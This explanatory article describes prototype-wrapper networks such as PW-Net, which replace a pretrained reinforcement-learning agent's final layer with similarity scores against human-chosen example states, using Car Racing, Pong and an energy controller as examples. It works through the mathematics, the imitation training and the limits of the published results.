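# Prototype wrappers for pretrained reinforcement-learning agents

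## A trained policy as an encoder and a final layer

A prototype wrapper is a new final stage for a neural network already trained to act, for instance to drive a simulated car or play a video game. The new stage picks each action by measuring how closely the current situation resembles a few stored examples, called prototypes, which a person can look at. The earlier layers don't change. If the original network outputs only a steering angle, the wrapped network also outputs a picture of a prototype that the current view resembles, such as an earlier left-hand bend.

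### The agent and its score

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and reward. At each step the agent receives a state, which describes its surroundings, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new state and a numerical reward. *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions* (Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, 2023) formalizes this in the usual way, as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change states, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The total reward over one episode is the return. The policy, written π, maps states to actions, and training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

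The running example is *Car Racing*, a driving game from Gymnasium, a standard library of practice environments. The state is a 96 × 96 colour image of the car and the track from above. The three controls are steering (from −1 for full left to +1 for full right), gas and brake. Each frame subtracts 0.1 points, and each new tile of track adds 1000/N points, where N is the number of tiles in the lap. A driver who visits every tile in 732 frames therefore scores 1000 − 73.2 = 926.8 points. Leaving the playfield subtracts 100 points and ends the episode.

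Jinay Jain trained the driving policy that several wrappers in this literature start from. According to Ecosyste.ms' copy of the project description, *Self-Driving Racecar with Proximal Policy Optimization*, the policy takes four consecutive frames as input, because a single frame carries little information about motion, and its mean score over 100 episodes is about 909. The wrapper papers report a score of about 219 for the same policy. They presumably count reward or end episodes differently, so only comparisons within one paper are very informative.

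### Cutting the network in two

Most policy networks end in a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds a constant. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, make this their one assumption about the pretrained network. Call everything before the last layer the encoder, f_enc, and call its output z. Then

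z = f_enc(s)

π(s) = W z + b = W f_enc(s) + b

where s is the state, W the weight matrix and b the vector of constants. The last stage, which turns z into an action, is the head. In the original agent the head is just W and b. A wrapper discards them and attaches a different head to the same z.

A toy driver with a three-number z and two controls makes this concrete. Suppose that for some image the encoder outputs z = (0.8, −0.3, 1.5). Let the steering weights be (0.5, −1.0, −0.4) with constant −0.3, and the gas weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.3) with constant 0.1. Then

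steering = 0.40 + 0.30 − 0.60 − 0.30 = −0.20

gas = 0.16 − 0.18 + 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.53

The car steers gently left at about half throttle. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but it doesn't explain why the policy chose this action, because nobody knows what 0.8 or −0.3 stands for. Training adjusted the encoder's weights to increase reward, and nothing in that process requires the first number to represent the sharpness of the bend or the second to represent speed.

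The weights don't show what the numbers in z mean either. Suppose an engineer replaces the first number in z with the sum of the first two, so that z becomes (0.5, −0.3, 1.5), and compensates by changing the steering weights to (0.5, −1.5, −0.4) and the gas weights to (0.2, 0.4, 0.3). The outputs are still −0.20 and 0.53, and they would match for every other image too, even though the second number's weight on steering has grown by half. In general, W z = (W M⁻¹)(M z) for any invertible matrix M, so infinitely many pairs of z and W produce exactly the same driving. We therefore can't tell from the driving alone what any single number or weight means. Real networks are also much bigger than this toy example. According to Vamshi and Yang, z has around 100 numbers, so three controls require about 300 weights.

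### Which policies split this way

The equation holds for the raw output of the last linear layer. The training algorithm determines what that output represents, and a function with no trained weights usually converts it into an action.

| Algorithm | Output of the last linear layer | Fixed step to an action |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, discrete actions | One logit (unnormalised score) per action | Softmax turns logits into probabilities; the agent samples or takes the likeliest |
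| PPO, continuous controls | Numbers that set a probability distribution for each control | The agent samples from the distribution or takes its mean |
| DQN | One action value (expected future reward) per action | The agent takes the action with the largest value |
| TD3 | One unbounded number per control | Tanh squashes it to between −1 and 1, then a constant rescales it |

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO. For simulated robots, it used a network with two hidden layers of 64 units that outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution, so z is the 64 values of the second hidden layer. Jain's driver is also a PPO agent, but its network outputs the parameters of a Beta distribution, which suits controls with hard limits. There is therefore one more step between its last layer and the steering command than the toy example suggests.

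The Pong agent that Vamshi and Yang wrap is a DQN (deep Q-network), which chooses among a short list of actions. It uses a "dueling" variant, which estimates the value of the state and the relative advantage of each action in separate branches, then adds them. The sum is linear in the last hidden values of the two branches, so the policy can still be split into an encoder and a final layer if z contains both sets of values.

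TD3's policy network outputs the control itself, and during training the algorithm adds random noise to that output for exploration (*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, 2018). In a typical example, from *Generative methods for sampling transition paths in molecular dynamics* (2022), a final linear layer maps 256 numbers to 2, and the network then applies tanh and multiplies by 10. The split between encoder and final layer has to come before the tanh. PPO and TD3 also train a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward, but a wrapper can ignore it because it does not choose actions.

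### Reasoning from examples

The replacement head comes from image classification. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) designed a classifier whose explanation would be part of its calculation, and trained it on handwritten digits. An encoder compresses each 784-pixel image to 40 numbers, and the network holds 15 prototypes, each a point in the same 40-dimensional space. The prototype layer computes the squared distance from the encoded image to each prototype, and a weight matrix turns the 15 distances into ten scores, one per digit. A large distance means a poor match, so the weight from a prototype to the digit it resembles is strongly negative, and an image far from the prototypical 0 gets a much lower score for the class 0.

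The prototypes began as random points, so Li and colleagues needed a way to make them recognisable. Their training objective has four terms. One penalises wrong answers, and another penalises poor reconstruction by a decoder, a network that turns the 40 numbers back into an image. The other two pull every prototype towards some training image and every training image towards some prototype. In a second experiment, on pictures of cars, the decoded prototypes stopped looking like real images when the last two terms were removed. On digits, the interpretable network reached 99.22% test accuracy, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network of similar design.

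Digits are easy to redraw and photographs are not. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, dropped the decoder and compared parts of images where the earlier network had compared whole ones. Their network, ProtoPNet, identifies bird species from ten prototypes per species. For every patch of the encoded image it takes the distance d to a prototype and converts it to a similarity score,

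sim = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

with ε a very small constant. At d² = 1 the score is about 0.7, at d² = 0.01 it is about 4.6, and far away it approaches zero. The best-matching patch supplies the score for that prototype, and the score for a species is a weighted sum over prototypes. In one worked case, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a prototypical head of that species and 4.392 against a prototypical wing, and those scores fed directly into the total that decided the answer.

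Training runs in three stages. In the first, the encoder and the prototypes learn together while the last layer's weights stay fixed, at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 otherwise. The objective pulls images toward prototypes of their own species and away from those of others. The second stage moves each prototype onto the nearest patch from a real training image of its species, so the prototype can be shown as that patch without a decoder. The third stage trains only the last layer's weights. Chen and colleagues tried this with six standard encoders. Accuracy rose with two of them and fell by at most 3.5 percentage points with the others.

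ProtoPNet started a small field. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 papers on part-prototype models, 42 of them about images, and found that practitioners still rarely choose these models over black boxes.

Li and Chen and their colleagues trained the encoder and the prototypes together, so the encoder learned to place similar things close to each other. Jain trained his driver's encoder for reward, without prototypes, so distances between its z vectors may not reflect any resemblance a person would recognise. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) addresses this with a wrapper called PW-Net, which passes z through small trained projection networks before comparing it with the prototypes.

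### What "without retraining" covers

Using a wrapper requires training a new head but not retraining the agent. The encoder is frozen, meaning its weights keep their values from the end of the original training. The head learns by imitation, with no further reinforcement learning.

The procedure starts with a recording. The original agent runs in its environment for n steps, and the researcher stores each encoded state zᵢ along with the action aᵢ that the original agent chose. The new head then computes its own action a′ᵢ from zᵢ, and gradient descent adjusts the head to shrink the gap. For continuous controls a natural measure of the gap is the mean squared error,

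L = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖a′ᵢ − aᵢ‖²

The loss L does not include reward, so this is ordinary supervised learning with the original agent as the teacher. Borzillo and colleagues call it distillation or behaviour cloning. Some wrappers train only part of the head. In the algorithm of *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (2023), people choose the prototype states and set the output weights by hand, so gradient descent changes only the projection weights.

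All this is cheap. Schulman and colleagues gave their agents a million steps of practice on each simulated robot, while Vamshi and Yang train the wrapper's head with ten passes over the recorded data. (Their method for choosing the prototypes takes longer.)

Imitation also has drawbacks. If the original driver brakes too late for hairpins, a head that copies it well will too. Borzillo and colleagues list dependence on an existing agent as one limitation of their method. The recording also covers only states that the original agent reached. If small errors carry the wrapped agent towards the grass, it may see views unlike any in the recording, and the low value of L on the recording does not guarantee how it will act there.

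### Three things to measure

Papers on wrappers make three kinds of claim, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for another.

Return is the simplest. Let the wrapped agent drive, add up the reward, and compare the total with the original agent's.

Action agreement measures how closely the two agents' actions match in the same state. For discrete actions, it is the share of states in which they choose the same action, and for continuous controls, it is the mean squared error between their outputs. Borzillo and colleagues measured agreement and return for PW-Net and for their own variant, Shared-PW-Net, which learns its prototypes, and the two measures did not move together. In Car Racing, the returns were almost equal, 218.57 for PW-Net and 219.35 for Shared-PW-Net, against 218.41 for the original agent, but the errors were 0.06 and 0.44. In Pong, Shared-PW-Net chose the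 original agent's action only 88% of the time and still scored higher than it, 13.03 against 11.94.

A wrapper can match the original agent's return in Pong without always choosing the same actions. Pong has six actions, but the paddle only moves up and down, so some disagreements are between actions with the same effect. Others happen while the ball is at the far side of the screen, when the choice hardly matters. Conversely, a driving agent that matches the original on 99% of frames but fails on the one sharp bend leaves the track and loses the rest of the lap. A matching return is therefore weak evidence that a wrapper has copied the original agent's behaviour, and high agreement doesn't guarantee a good score.

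A faithful explanation names what determined the action, and neither of the other measures tests for this. Suppose the wrapped driver steers left, and the stored picture with the highest similarity score shows a left-hand bend. Even if the return is excellent and the steering is identical to the original's, the score may be high because the car is moving at the same speed in both scenes, with the bend contributing little. A person looking at the two pictures would wrongly conclude that the bend explained the steering. Li and colleagues warned of this sort of danger in explanations fitted to a finished network, where one can often produce several conflicting explanations that are all convincing but incorrect.

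Chen and colleagues wrote that ProtoPNet's explanations are "actually used during classification". A similar claim applies to a wrapped agent, because its action is computed from the similarity scores. It doesn't apply to the original agent, which computed W z + b without comparing anything with a prototype. Even if the two agents always chose the same action, that would not show that they chose it for the same reasons.

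## PW-Net: how the prototype layer replaces the final layer

In *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, Kenny, Tucker and Shah set out to build an agent "forced to use human-friendly prototypes in its decisions". The last step of the original agent's calculation takes in around 100 numbers that nobody can name. PW-Net (Prototype-Wrapper Network) replaces these with one similarity score per prototype, so the current state can affect the action only through those scores.

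For Car Racing, the prototypes cover four common situations: "right turn", "left turn", "accelerate" and "brake", as listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, a copy of the description published with the code. The designers chose these situations, and the weights that connect them to the controls, before training the new head.

### From a recording to a score

The procedure starts by recording encoded states and actions, as described earlier. Because the encoder is frozen, each recorded state needs to pass through it only once.

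A person then picks the prototype states. In Car Racing, they look through recorded views for, say, a clear left-hand bend. Jain's driver takes four consecutive frames as input, so each prototype is also a set of four frames.

In many tasks, the state is a list of positions and speeds, so there is no image to inspect. When Vamshi and Yang re-ran PW-Net on such tasks, they chose prototypes by starting from the actions. For each prototype, they defined an ideal action, with one control at 1 or −1 and all the others at 0, and used the closest recorded sample.

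People can also invent prototypes. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* applies the PW-Net design to a solar plant with a battery and a hydrogen store. One of its prototypes has a high electricity price, very little solar power, a full battery and an empty hydrogen tank. The battery should obviously discharge so that the operator can sell the electricity. An invented state like this is easy to understand, but the original agent may never have encountered a similar one in training, in which case training would have had little influence on the encoder's output for it.

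Once the recording and the prototypes are in place, PW-Net computes an action in five steps. Let i label an action (or a control, such as steering) and j label its prototypes. Let s be the current state and sᵢⱼ the state of the jth prototype for action i.

1. The frozen encoder turns the current state into a vector: z = f_enc(s).
2. A projection network hᵢⱼ, one for each prototype, maps z to a new vector: zᵢⱼ = hᵢⱼ(z).
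3. The prototype state goes through the same encoder and the same projection: pᵢⱼ = hᵢⱼ(f_enc(sᵢⱼ)).
4. The distance d between zᵢⱼ and pᵢⱼ gives a similarity score: sim = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)).
5. Each action is a weighted sum of its own scores: a′ᵢ = Σⱼ W′ᵢⱼ sim(zᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ).

PW-Net applies the score that Chen and colleagues used for patches of bird photographs to whole states. The matrix W′ replaces W in the original head, and there is no constant b.

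The third step guarantees that every prototype is a real example. Each point pᵢⱼ is the projection of a state that somebody chose, so there is a state to show throughout training, whereas a ProtoPNet prototype becomes a real example only in the second stage. The point moves during training because the projection changes, but it still comes from the same state. The projections stop changing when training ends, so the energy-storage algorithm stores all the pᵢⱼ, and the running agent only has to encode and project the current state.

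Each prototype has its own projection, so similarity can be measured differently for each one. Two views of the track might be similar for steering because the road bends the same way in both, but very different for braking because the car is going twice as fast in one. A single distance measured directly on z would make the two views equally similar for both actions.

### A steering decision in numbers

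Here is an example of one decision, with invented numbers. Let ε = 0.0001, and suppose the projections put the current view at the squared distances shown below. The weight from "left turn" to steering is −1, since −1 means full left, and the weight from "right turn" to steering is +1. The other two prototypes each have a weight of +1 to their own controls.

| Prototype | Squared distance d² | Similarity score | Control | Weight | Contribution |
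|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.1 | 2.40 | Steering | −1 | −2.40 |
| Right turn | 4 | 0.22 | Steering | +1 | +0.22 |
| Accelerate | 1 | 0.69 | Gas | +1 | +0.69 |
| Brake | 100 | 0.01 | Brake | +1 | +0.01 |

The first score comes from log(1.1 / 0.1001) and the second from log(5 / 4.0001). The two steering contributions add up to about −2.17, which has to be brought into the steering range of −1 to +1. Borzillo and colleagues end their equations for PW-Net at the weighted sum. In their own variant, they put the steering sum through tanh and the gas and brake sums through ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Doing the same here gives a steering value of tanh(−2.17) ≈ −0.97. The car turns almost fully left, with gas at 0.69 and hardly any brake.

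The score rises steeply near a prototype and is nearly flat far from it. Halving the squared distance to "left turn" from 0.1 to 0.05 would raise that score from 2.40 to 3.04, while halving the squared distance to "right turn" from 4 to 2 would raise its score only from 0.22 to 0.41. Close matches therefore make up most of the sum, and a user who looks at the one or two highest scores usually sees most of the calculation.

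### What people set and what training changes

| Part | Values come from |
|---|---|
| Encoder f_enc | The original agent's training; frozen |
| Prototype states sᵢⱼ | A person's choice |
| Weights W′ | A person's choice |
| Constant ε | A person's choice; 0.00001 in the energy-storage system |
| Projection networks hᵢⱼ | Imitation training |

Only the last row changes during training. For continuous controls, the loss is the mean squared error L defined earlier. In the energy-storage algorithm, the loss is described only as the gap between the two agents' actions, without a formula. If the wrapped driver steered too little to the left, gradient descent can reduce the error by adjusting the projection so that the current state lands closer to "left turn" or further from "right turn". It can't change the weight on either score.

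Fixing W′ by hand makes the head less flexible, but the energy-storage paper accepts this because a learned matrix could tie each prototype to several actions, including unwanted ones. For example, training might give "left turn" a weight of −0.6 on steering, 0.4 on gas and −0.3 on the brake, and give "accelerate" a weight of 0.5 on steering. The head might then copy the original agent better, but the name "accelerate" would no longer describe what the prototype does. Hand-set weights keep the last step simple enough to understand at a glance. In the energy system, the battery's charging power is the score for "typical moment to charge" minus the score for "typical moment to discharge".

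The readable part is only a small share of the new head. Suppose z has 100 numbers and each of the four projections is a single linear layer with 50 outputs. The projections then contain 4 × (100 × 50 + 50) = 20,200 trained parameters, compared with 303 in the original head for three controls. PW-Net therefore makes the last step readable by adding a larger, unreadable step before it. The scores may or may not have a meaning that a person would recognise, depending on what the projections learn.

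Training the projections still takes little computation. In their runs of PW-Net, Vamshi and Yang used Adam, a common form of gradient descent, with a step size that starts at 0.01 and shrinks by a factor of 0.97 as training goes on. They trained each wrapper five times and ran it for 30 episodes after each training run. In the published code, one script records the original agent, and others train PW-Net and its competitors on the recording.

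### Linear or multi-layer projections

Accounts of PW-Net differ on the projection networks. Borzillo and colleagues call each hᵢⱼ a "separate linear layer". In the code's own description, listed on Ecosyste.ms, they are MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which are stacks of linear layers with a simple nonlinear function between them. The difference affects what the head can compute, and the code's description is the better guide to what Kenny and colleagues ran.

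Take the linear case first. If h(z) = A z + c, and z* is the encoded prototype state, then

h(z) − h(z*) = A (z − z*)

d² = (z − z*)ᵀ AᵀA (z − z*)

The constant c cancels, leaving a squared distance in which A stretches some directions and shrinks others. If A shrinks a direction to zero, differences between states in that direction don't affect the score. In every other direction, d² grows steadily as z moves away from the prototype z*, so the score is highest at the prototype and falls as z moves away.

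This suits driving poorly. Suppose the "right turn" prototype shows an ordinary bend and the car reaches a hairpin. The hairpin needs more steering, but it scores lower than an ordinary bend would because it is less similar to the prototype.

A toy example in which the projection outputs a single number shows how large the effect can be. That number is the original agent's steering value, and both turning prototypes use the same projection. The example uses ε = 0.0001, weights of −1 and +1, and tanh as before. It compares two choices of prototypes: a pair of ordinary bends where the original agent steers at −0.5 and +0.5, and a pair of hairpins where it steers at −1 and +1.

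| Original agent's steering | Wrapped agent's steering, ordinary bends as prototypes | Wrapped agent's steering, hairpins as prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

With ordinary bends as prototypes, the wrapped car steers harder in a medium bend than in a hairpin. With hairpins as prototypes, steering at least rises as the bends get sharper, although it is still too strong in intermediate bends. Training could improve the match by rescaling the projection, but no linear projection can move the peak away from the prototype. Designers who use linear projections therefore have a practical reason to choose extreme examples. For tasks without pictures, Vamshi and Yang's recipe picks such examples, with one control at 1 or −1 and the rest at 0.

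A multi-layer projection can map every sharp right-hand bend, from the prototype's to the tightest hairpin, to nearly the same point, so that they all get a high score and strong steering. This extra flexibility also makes the score harder to interpret. With a linear projection, a high score at least means that z is close to z* in the directions that A keeps, whereas an MLP can map two very different vectors to the same point.

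### Why the wrapped agent can still drive

PW-Net can replace a trained policy's final layer with one built for readability, with little loss in performance, because the original agent computes its action from z alone. Whatever the agent uses to steer, such as the bend ahead or the car's speed, is therefore already in z in some form. The new head receives the same z and has to reproduce a function of it, which for raw outputs is only W z + b. The unchanged encoder still handles the difficult task of turning pixels into useful numbers.

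This argument also covers agents whose last layer doesn't output the action directly. Jain's driver outputs the parameters of a probability distribution for each control, and the mean of that distribution is still a function of z, though a more complicated one. If the researcher instead records actions that the agent sampled from the distribution, the same z can come with different actions, and the head that minimizes squared error outputs their average.

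So z contains enough information for good driving, but PW-Net may not extract it. The projections could be too small, or the prototypes badly chosen. If someone picked four views of the same straight as prototypes, the head's four comparisons would barely distinguish one bend from another, at least with linear projections. A good copy is possible, but only measuring return and action agreement can show whether training finds one.

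The training objective doesn't support Vamshi and Yang's argument that PW-Net can sometimes generalise better than the original agent. They reason that the head takes the original policy as one input signal and the choice of prototypes as another, so it doesn't have to mimic the policy completely. But the loss contains no reward and no human judgement of good driving, and any departure from the original action on a recorded state increases it. Imperfect copying could still improve the agent's behaviour by accident. For example, if the original agent's steering jitters from frame to frame, a head too simple to copy the jitter might produce a smoother average, though nothing in the method makes an improvement more likely than a change for the worse.

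### Why the copy is only approximate

The prototype layer cannot exactly copy the original final layer, W z + b, because its scores are bounded. Since ε is smaller than 1, d² + 1 is larger than d² + ε, so every score is positive. The score is largest when d = 0, where it equals log(1/ε). This is about 9.21 for ε = 0.0001 and about 11.5 for the energy system's 0.00001. A weighted sum of a few such scores therefore stays within fixed limits, while the output of W z + b grows without limit as z moves farther in almost any direction. The prototype layer can still match the original closely on recorded states, but it cannot do so for every z.

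Because scores are positive, a single prototype can push a control in only one direction. Steering needs both directions, so it has two prototypes, with weights −1 and +1. The energy system has the same problem because one number controls the battery, positive for charging and negative for discharging. That number is split into two parts, each with its own prototype, with weights of +1 and −1.

In the worked example, the brake's output can never be exactly zero because its only prototype has a positive weight. To keep the brake below 0.01, the projection has to put every ordinary driving state at a squared distance of about 100 or more from the "brake" prototype. At a squared distance of 9, the brake would be at about 0.11 and slow the car throughout the lap. The projection can learn to keep those states far away during training, since the loss penalises unwanted braking. A designer could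 also add a "no braking" prototype with a weight of −1, and ReLU would then turn a negative sum into zero.

The upper limit on the score matters most at the prototypes themselves. If the current state is the prototype state, the distance is zero under any projection, so the score is 9.21 before and after training. Suppose the original agent steers at 0.5 in the state that a person chose as "right turn". To reproduce this, the wrapped agent needs a steering sum of 0.55, because tanh(0.55) ≈ 0.5. Since the "right turn" score is fixed at 9.21, the "left turn" score would have to be 8.66, which requires a squared distance below 0.0001. The projections would therefore have to make the two bends almost identical. In practice the wrapped agent will steer at full lock there instead of at 0.5, and it will do the same in states that project very close to the prototype.

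Physical limits can hide such oversized outputs. In the energy system, a state identical to the charging prototype gets a score of about 11.5. The simulation then cuts the charging power to what the battery can still absorb over the hour. If one unit is a full battery and charging efficiency is 0.9, an empty battery can take at most 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 units, so any larger sum has the same effect as 1.11. These limits don't hide oversized outputs when a control has to settle at a middle value.

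Matching the action also leaves the individual scores partly undetermined. For a target steering value of 0.5, one solution puts the current view at squared distances of 1 from "right turn" and 6.5 from "left turn", with scores of 0.69 and 0.14. Another has squared distances of 0.1 and about 0.19, with scores of 2.40 and 1.83. Both give steering of about 0.5, so their losses are nearly the same and imitation training barely favors one over the other. But a user would read the first as "a little like a right turn" and the second as "very like a right turn, and nearly as much like a left turn".

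### When the agent chooses from a list

In Pong, the agent picks one of six actions at every step, so the head only has to rank them correctly. Each action has its own prototypes, and the weighted sum in step five becomes that action's score. The agent takes the action with the highest score. With one prototype per action and all weights at 1, this is the same as choosing the action whose prototype is nearest, with each distance measured in that prototype's own projected space.

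For training, the standard loss for choices of this kind is cross-entropy. It first turns the action scores into probabilities with softmax, then falls as the probability of the original agent's choice rises:

L(ψ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(aᵢ | zᵢ; ψ)

Here ψ stands for all the projections' weights together, and i runs over the n recorded states.

With one prototype per action and weights of 1, the probabilities have a simple form. Softmax exponentiates each score, which cancels the logarithm:

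exp(sim) = (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ≈ 1 + 1/d²

When d² is much larger than ε, the probability of an action is approximately proportional to 1 + 1/d². For example, in a simplified game with three actions, "up", "down" and "stay", the current state might lie at squared distances of 0.2, 1.5 and 3 from the prototypes for these actions. The three terms are then 6, 1.67 and 1.33, which add up to 9, so the probabilities are about 67%, 19% and 15%.

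The limits of the score matter less in Pong than in driving. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the output of softmax, so it doesn't matter that all scores are positive, and no action needs a prototype with a negative weight. The upper limit hardly matters either, because an action with a score of 9.21 gets a probability of about 99.95% when the other five actions have scores near zero. Even so, Borzillo and colleagues found that PW-Net chose the same action as the original Pong agent in 88.93% of states.

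The original Pong agent is a DQN, whose last layer estimates the future reward of each action. When PW-Net trains only on the chosen actions, its scores don't estimate future reward, so a high score doesn't indicate a high expected reward. One of the six actions could score 9.21 because the game position closely matches a prototype, even if the expected reward is low for all six.

The new head has a fixed default that the original lacks: all scores approach zero when a state is far from every prototype. A discrete agent then gives every action about the same probability, and the wrapped driver steers straight ahead with no gas and no brake. Four low scores could warn a user that a situation is unfamiliar, but this warning is unreliable because distance is measured in the projected space, which was trained only on states from the recording. An out-of-distribution state, such as a red obstacle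 on the track, can land next to the "accelerate" prototype and get a high score.

### What a user sees for one decision

For the left-hand bend in the worked example, the explanation shows the current view, the four named prototype pictures with their scores, and the resulting action. The scores are 2.40 for "left turn", 0.69 for "accelerate", 0.22 for "right turn" and 0.01 for "brake". Ecosyste.ms describes a comparable decision from the PW-Net paper, in which the current state is most similar to "turning left" and "accelerating", so those prototypes get high scores and produce the action.

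The user can redo the last step by hand and also calculate how the action would change under different conditions. If the "left turn" score had been 1.00, the steering sum would have been −0.78 and the car would have steered at −0.65. Removing the "accelerate" prototype would reduce the gas to zero and leave the steering unchanged. These calculations are exact for the wrapped agent. A picture that highlights important pixels in the original agent's input doesn't allow this kind of calculation, because the agent doesn't compute its action from that picture.

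The user can't see why a score is 2.40. The picture labelled "left turn" shows a bend, but also grass, a stretch of road behind the car, and the car's position in its lane. The projection has reduced all this to a list of numbers, and the display doesn't show which features those numbers still represent. If the display shows only one of the prototype's four frames, the user can't judge the car's motion either.

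The prototype's name is also an interpretation. A person labelled the state "left turn" and set its weight to −1, but the network never receives the label. If the person had labelled the same state "slow corner" and kept the weight, the wrapped agent would drive identically and the user would get a different explanation.

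## PW-Net tested: game scores, a user study and an energy controller

In *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, Kenny, Tucker and Shah claimed that PW-Net "does not worsen performance relative to black-box models" (networks whose reasoning nobody can read) and that people who see its prototypes know better when to trust the agent. The performance claim holds in most of the simulated tasks researchers have tried, though not quite in Pong. It is weaker in an early application outside games, an energy controller that earned 40% less than the original agent in the most realistic of four settings.

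### Returns in six environments

Kenny and colleagues tested PW-Net in four environments. The states are images in Car Racing and Pong. They are short lists of positions and speeds in BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot has to cross uneven ground, and in Lunar Lander, where a craft has to touch down between two flags. The original agents, all from public code, were Jain's PPO driver, a dueling DQN for Pong by Behçet Şentürk, a TD3 walker, and a lander trained with an actor-critic method. Vamshi and Yang later wrapped the same four agents and added two environments: Acrobot, where a two-link pendulum has to swing its tip above a line, and Humanoid Standup, where a simulated body has to get up from the floor.

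The experiments also include weaker wrappers for comparison. One uses k-means, an algorithm that groups the recorded z vectors into clusters, and takes the recorded state nearest to each cluster's centre as a prototype. Another, PW-Net*, learns its prototypes during training and then replaces each of them with the nearest recorded state. The returns in Vamshi and Yang are:

| Environment | Original agent | PW-Net | PW-Net* | k-means |
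|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.56 ± 0.85 | 220.72 ± 0.34 | −10.23 ± 2.20 | −1.56 ± 0.81 |
| Pong | 12.07 ± 0.39 | 10.72 ± 0.26 | 8.64 ± 1.27 | −19.47 ± 2.49 |
| BipedalWalker | 312.32 ± 0.21 | 308.27 ± 3.41 | 197.85 ± 52.19 | −105.68 ± 0.54 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.75 ± 1.08 | 216.38 ± 1.69 | 131.01 ± 89.52 | −423.41 ± 97.85 |
| Acrobot | −85.54 ± 3.37 | −84.67 ± 2.42 | – | – |
| Humanoid Standup | 74,930.50 ± 837.61 | 74,980.37 ± 816.84 | – | – |

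For Car Racing and Pong, Vamshi and Yang used the PW-Net figures that Kenny and colleagues reported, because nobody can faithfully reproduce prototypes that other people picked by eye. They re-ran only the original agents. In the other four environments, they ran both the original agents and PW-Net.

There is no sign that PW-Net lowers the agent's score in Car Racing. Borzillo and colleagues also found that the wrapped and original agents scored almost the same. PW-Net's score differs by about two points between the two papers, which is more than the difference between PW-Net and the original agent in either paper. In Lunar Lander, Acrobot and Humanoid Standup, the differences between the wrapped and original agents are also smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

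The walker is harder to judge. It lost 4 points out of 312, which could easily be chance, but its results varied about 16 times as much as the original agent's. The average could hide rare falls. In Gymnasium's version of the task, a fall costs 100 points and ends the episode, so a walker that falls at the start gets about −100. One such fall in 150 test episodes (five training runs with 30 episodes each) would lower the average by 412/150 ≈ 2.7 points, so one or two would explain the whole gap. That may not be what happened, but it shows why a 1% lower return could matter a lot to the owner of a real robot.

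### One point per game in Pong

Borzillo and colleagues also report the Pong figure of 10.72 ± 0.26, next to 11.94 ± 0.16 for the original agent. They ran 30 episodes for each of 15 random seeds, but Vamshi and Yang attribute the same figure to the original PW-Net paper. Two separate experiments are unlikely to match to two decimals in both the average and the spread, so this is almost certainly a single measurement that later papers copied and shouldn't count as a replication.

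Even so, the loss looks real. The gap between 11.94 and 10.72 is 1.22 points. If both ± figures are standard errors, that is about four times the combined uncertainty of √(0.26² + 0.16²) ≈ 0.31. If they are standard deviations across seeds, as Borzillo and colleagues describe theirs, the evidence for a loss is even stronger. The gap between 10.72 and the 12.07 that Vamshi and Yang measured for the original agent is 1.35 points, nearly three times the combined uncertainty of those two scores.

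A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the return is the difference between the two scores. If an agent always wins, an average return of 11.94 means it concedes about nine points per game, and 10.72 means it concedes about ten. So the wrapped agent still wins comfortably, but it concedes roughly one more point per game and its return is about 10% lower. The claim that the wrapper "does not worsen performance" is therefore wrong for Pong if performance means return, though it is a fair summary for someone who only cares about winning.

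The loss is consistent with PW-Net's action agreement in Pong, which is only about 89%. Even if most of the differing actions are harmless, a few at the wrong moment would be enough to lose a point.

### What the weak baselines can tell us

PW-Net beats k-means by a wide margin wherever the table has both. Its average return is also higher than that of PW-Net*, but only by about two points in Pong, and in Lunar Lander PW-Net* varies too much for a firm comparison. The two methods differ in several ways, any of which could have caused the drop. PW-Net* uses prototypes found by an algorithm instead of chosen by people, it has one projection network for all of them, and in the version that Borzillo and colleagues describe, it also learns the output weights. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that prototypes chosen by people are better, although *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning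 for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* draws this conclusion from similar comparisons.

The results for PW-Net* also depend heavily on who builds it. On the same Car Racing driver, Borzillo and colleagues got a return of 112.05, compared with −10.23 in the table above. Their version had a mean squared error of 343.80 against the original agent's actions. Steering runs from −1 to +1, and gas and brake from 0 to 1, so the squared errors for legal actions can add up to at most 6. The outputs must have gone far outside the legal range, and the simulator presumably cut them back. Such a wrapper is badly tuned, so beating it is weak evidence about human judgement. Shared-PW-Net, which learns its prototypes in a different way, matched PW-Net's return in Car Racing.

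The k-means results point to a different cause. In Pong, k-means averaged −19.47, a loss of about 21 to 1.5. The energy-storage paper describes this baseline as clustering the z vectors directly and then learning the output weights, which suggests that it has no projection networks. If so, it compares states by everything the encoder stores, including features that don't matter for the action, and its failure is evidence that the trained projections account for much of PW-Net's performance.

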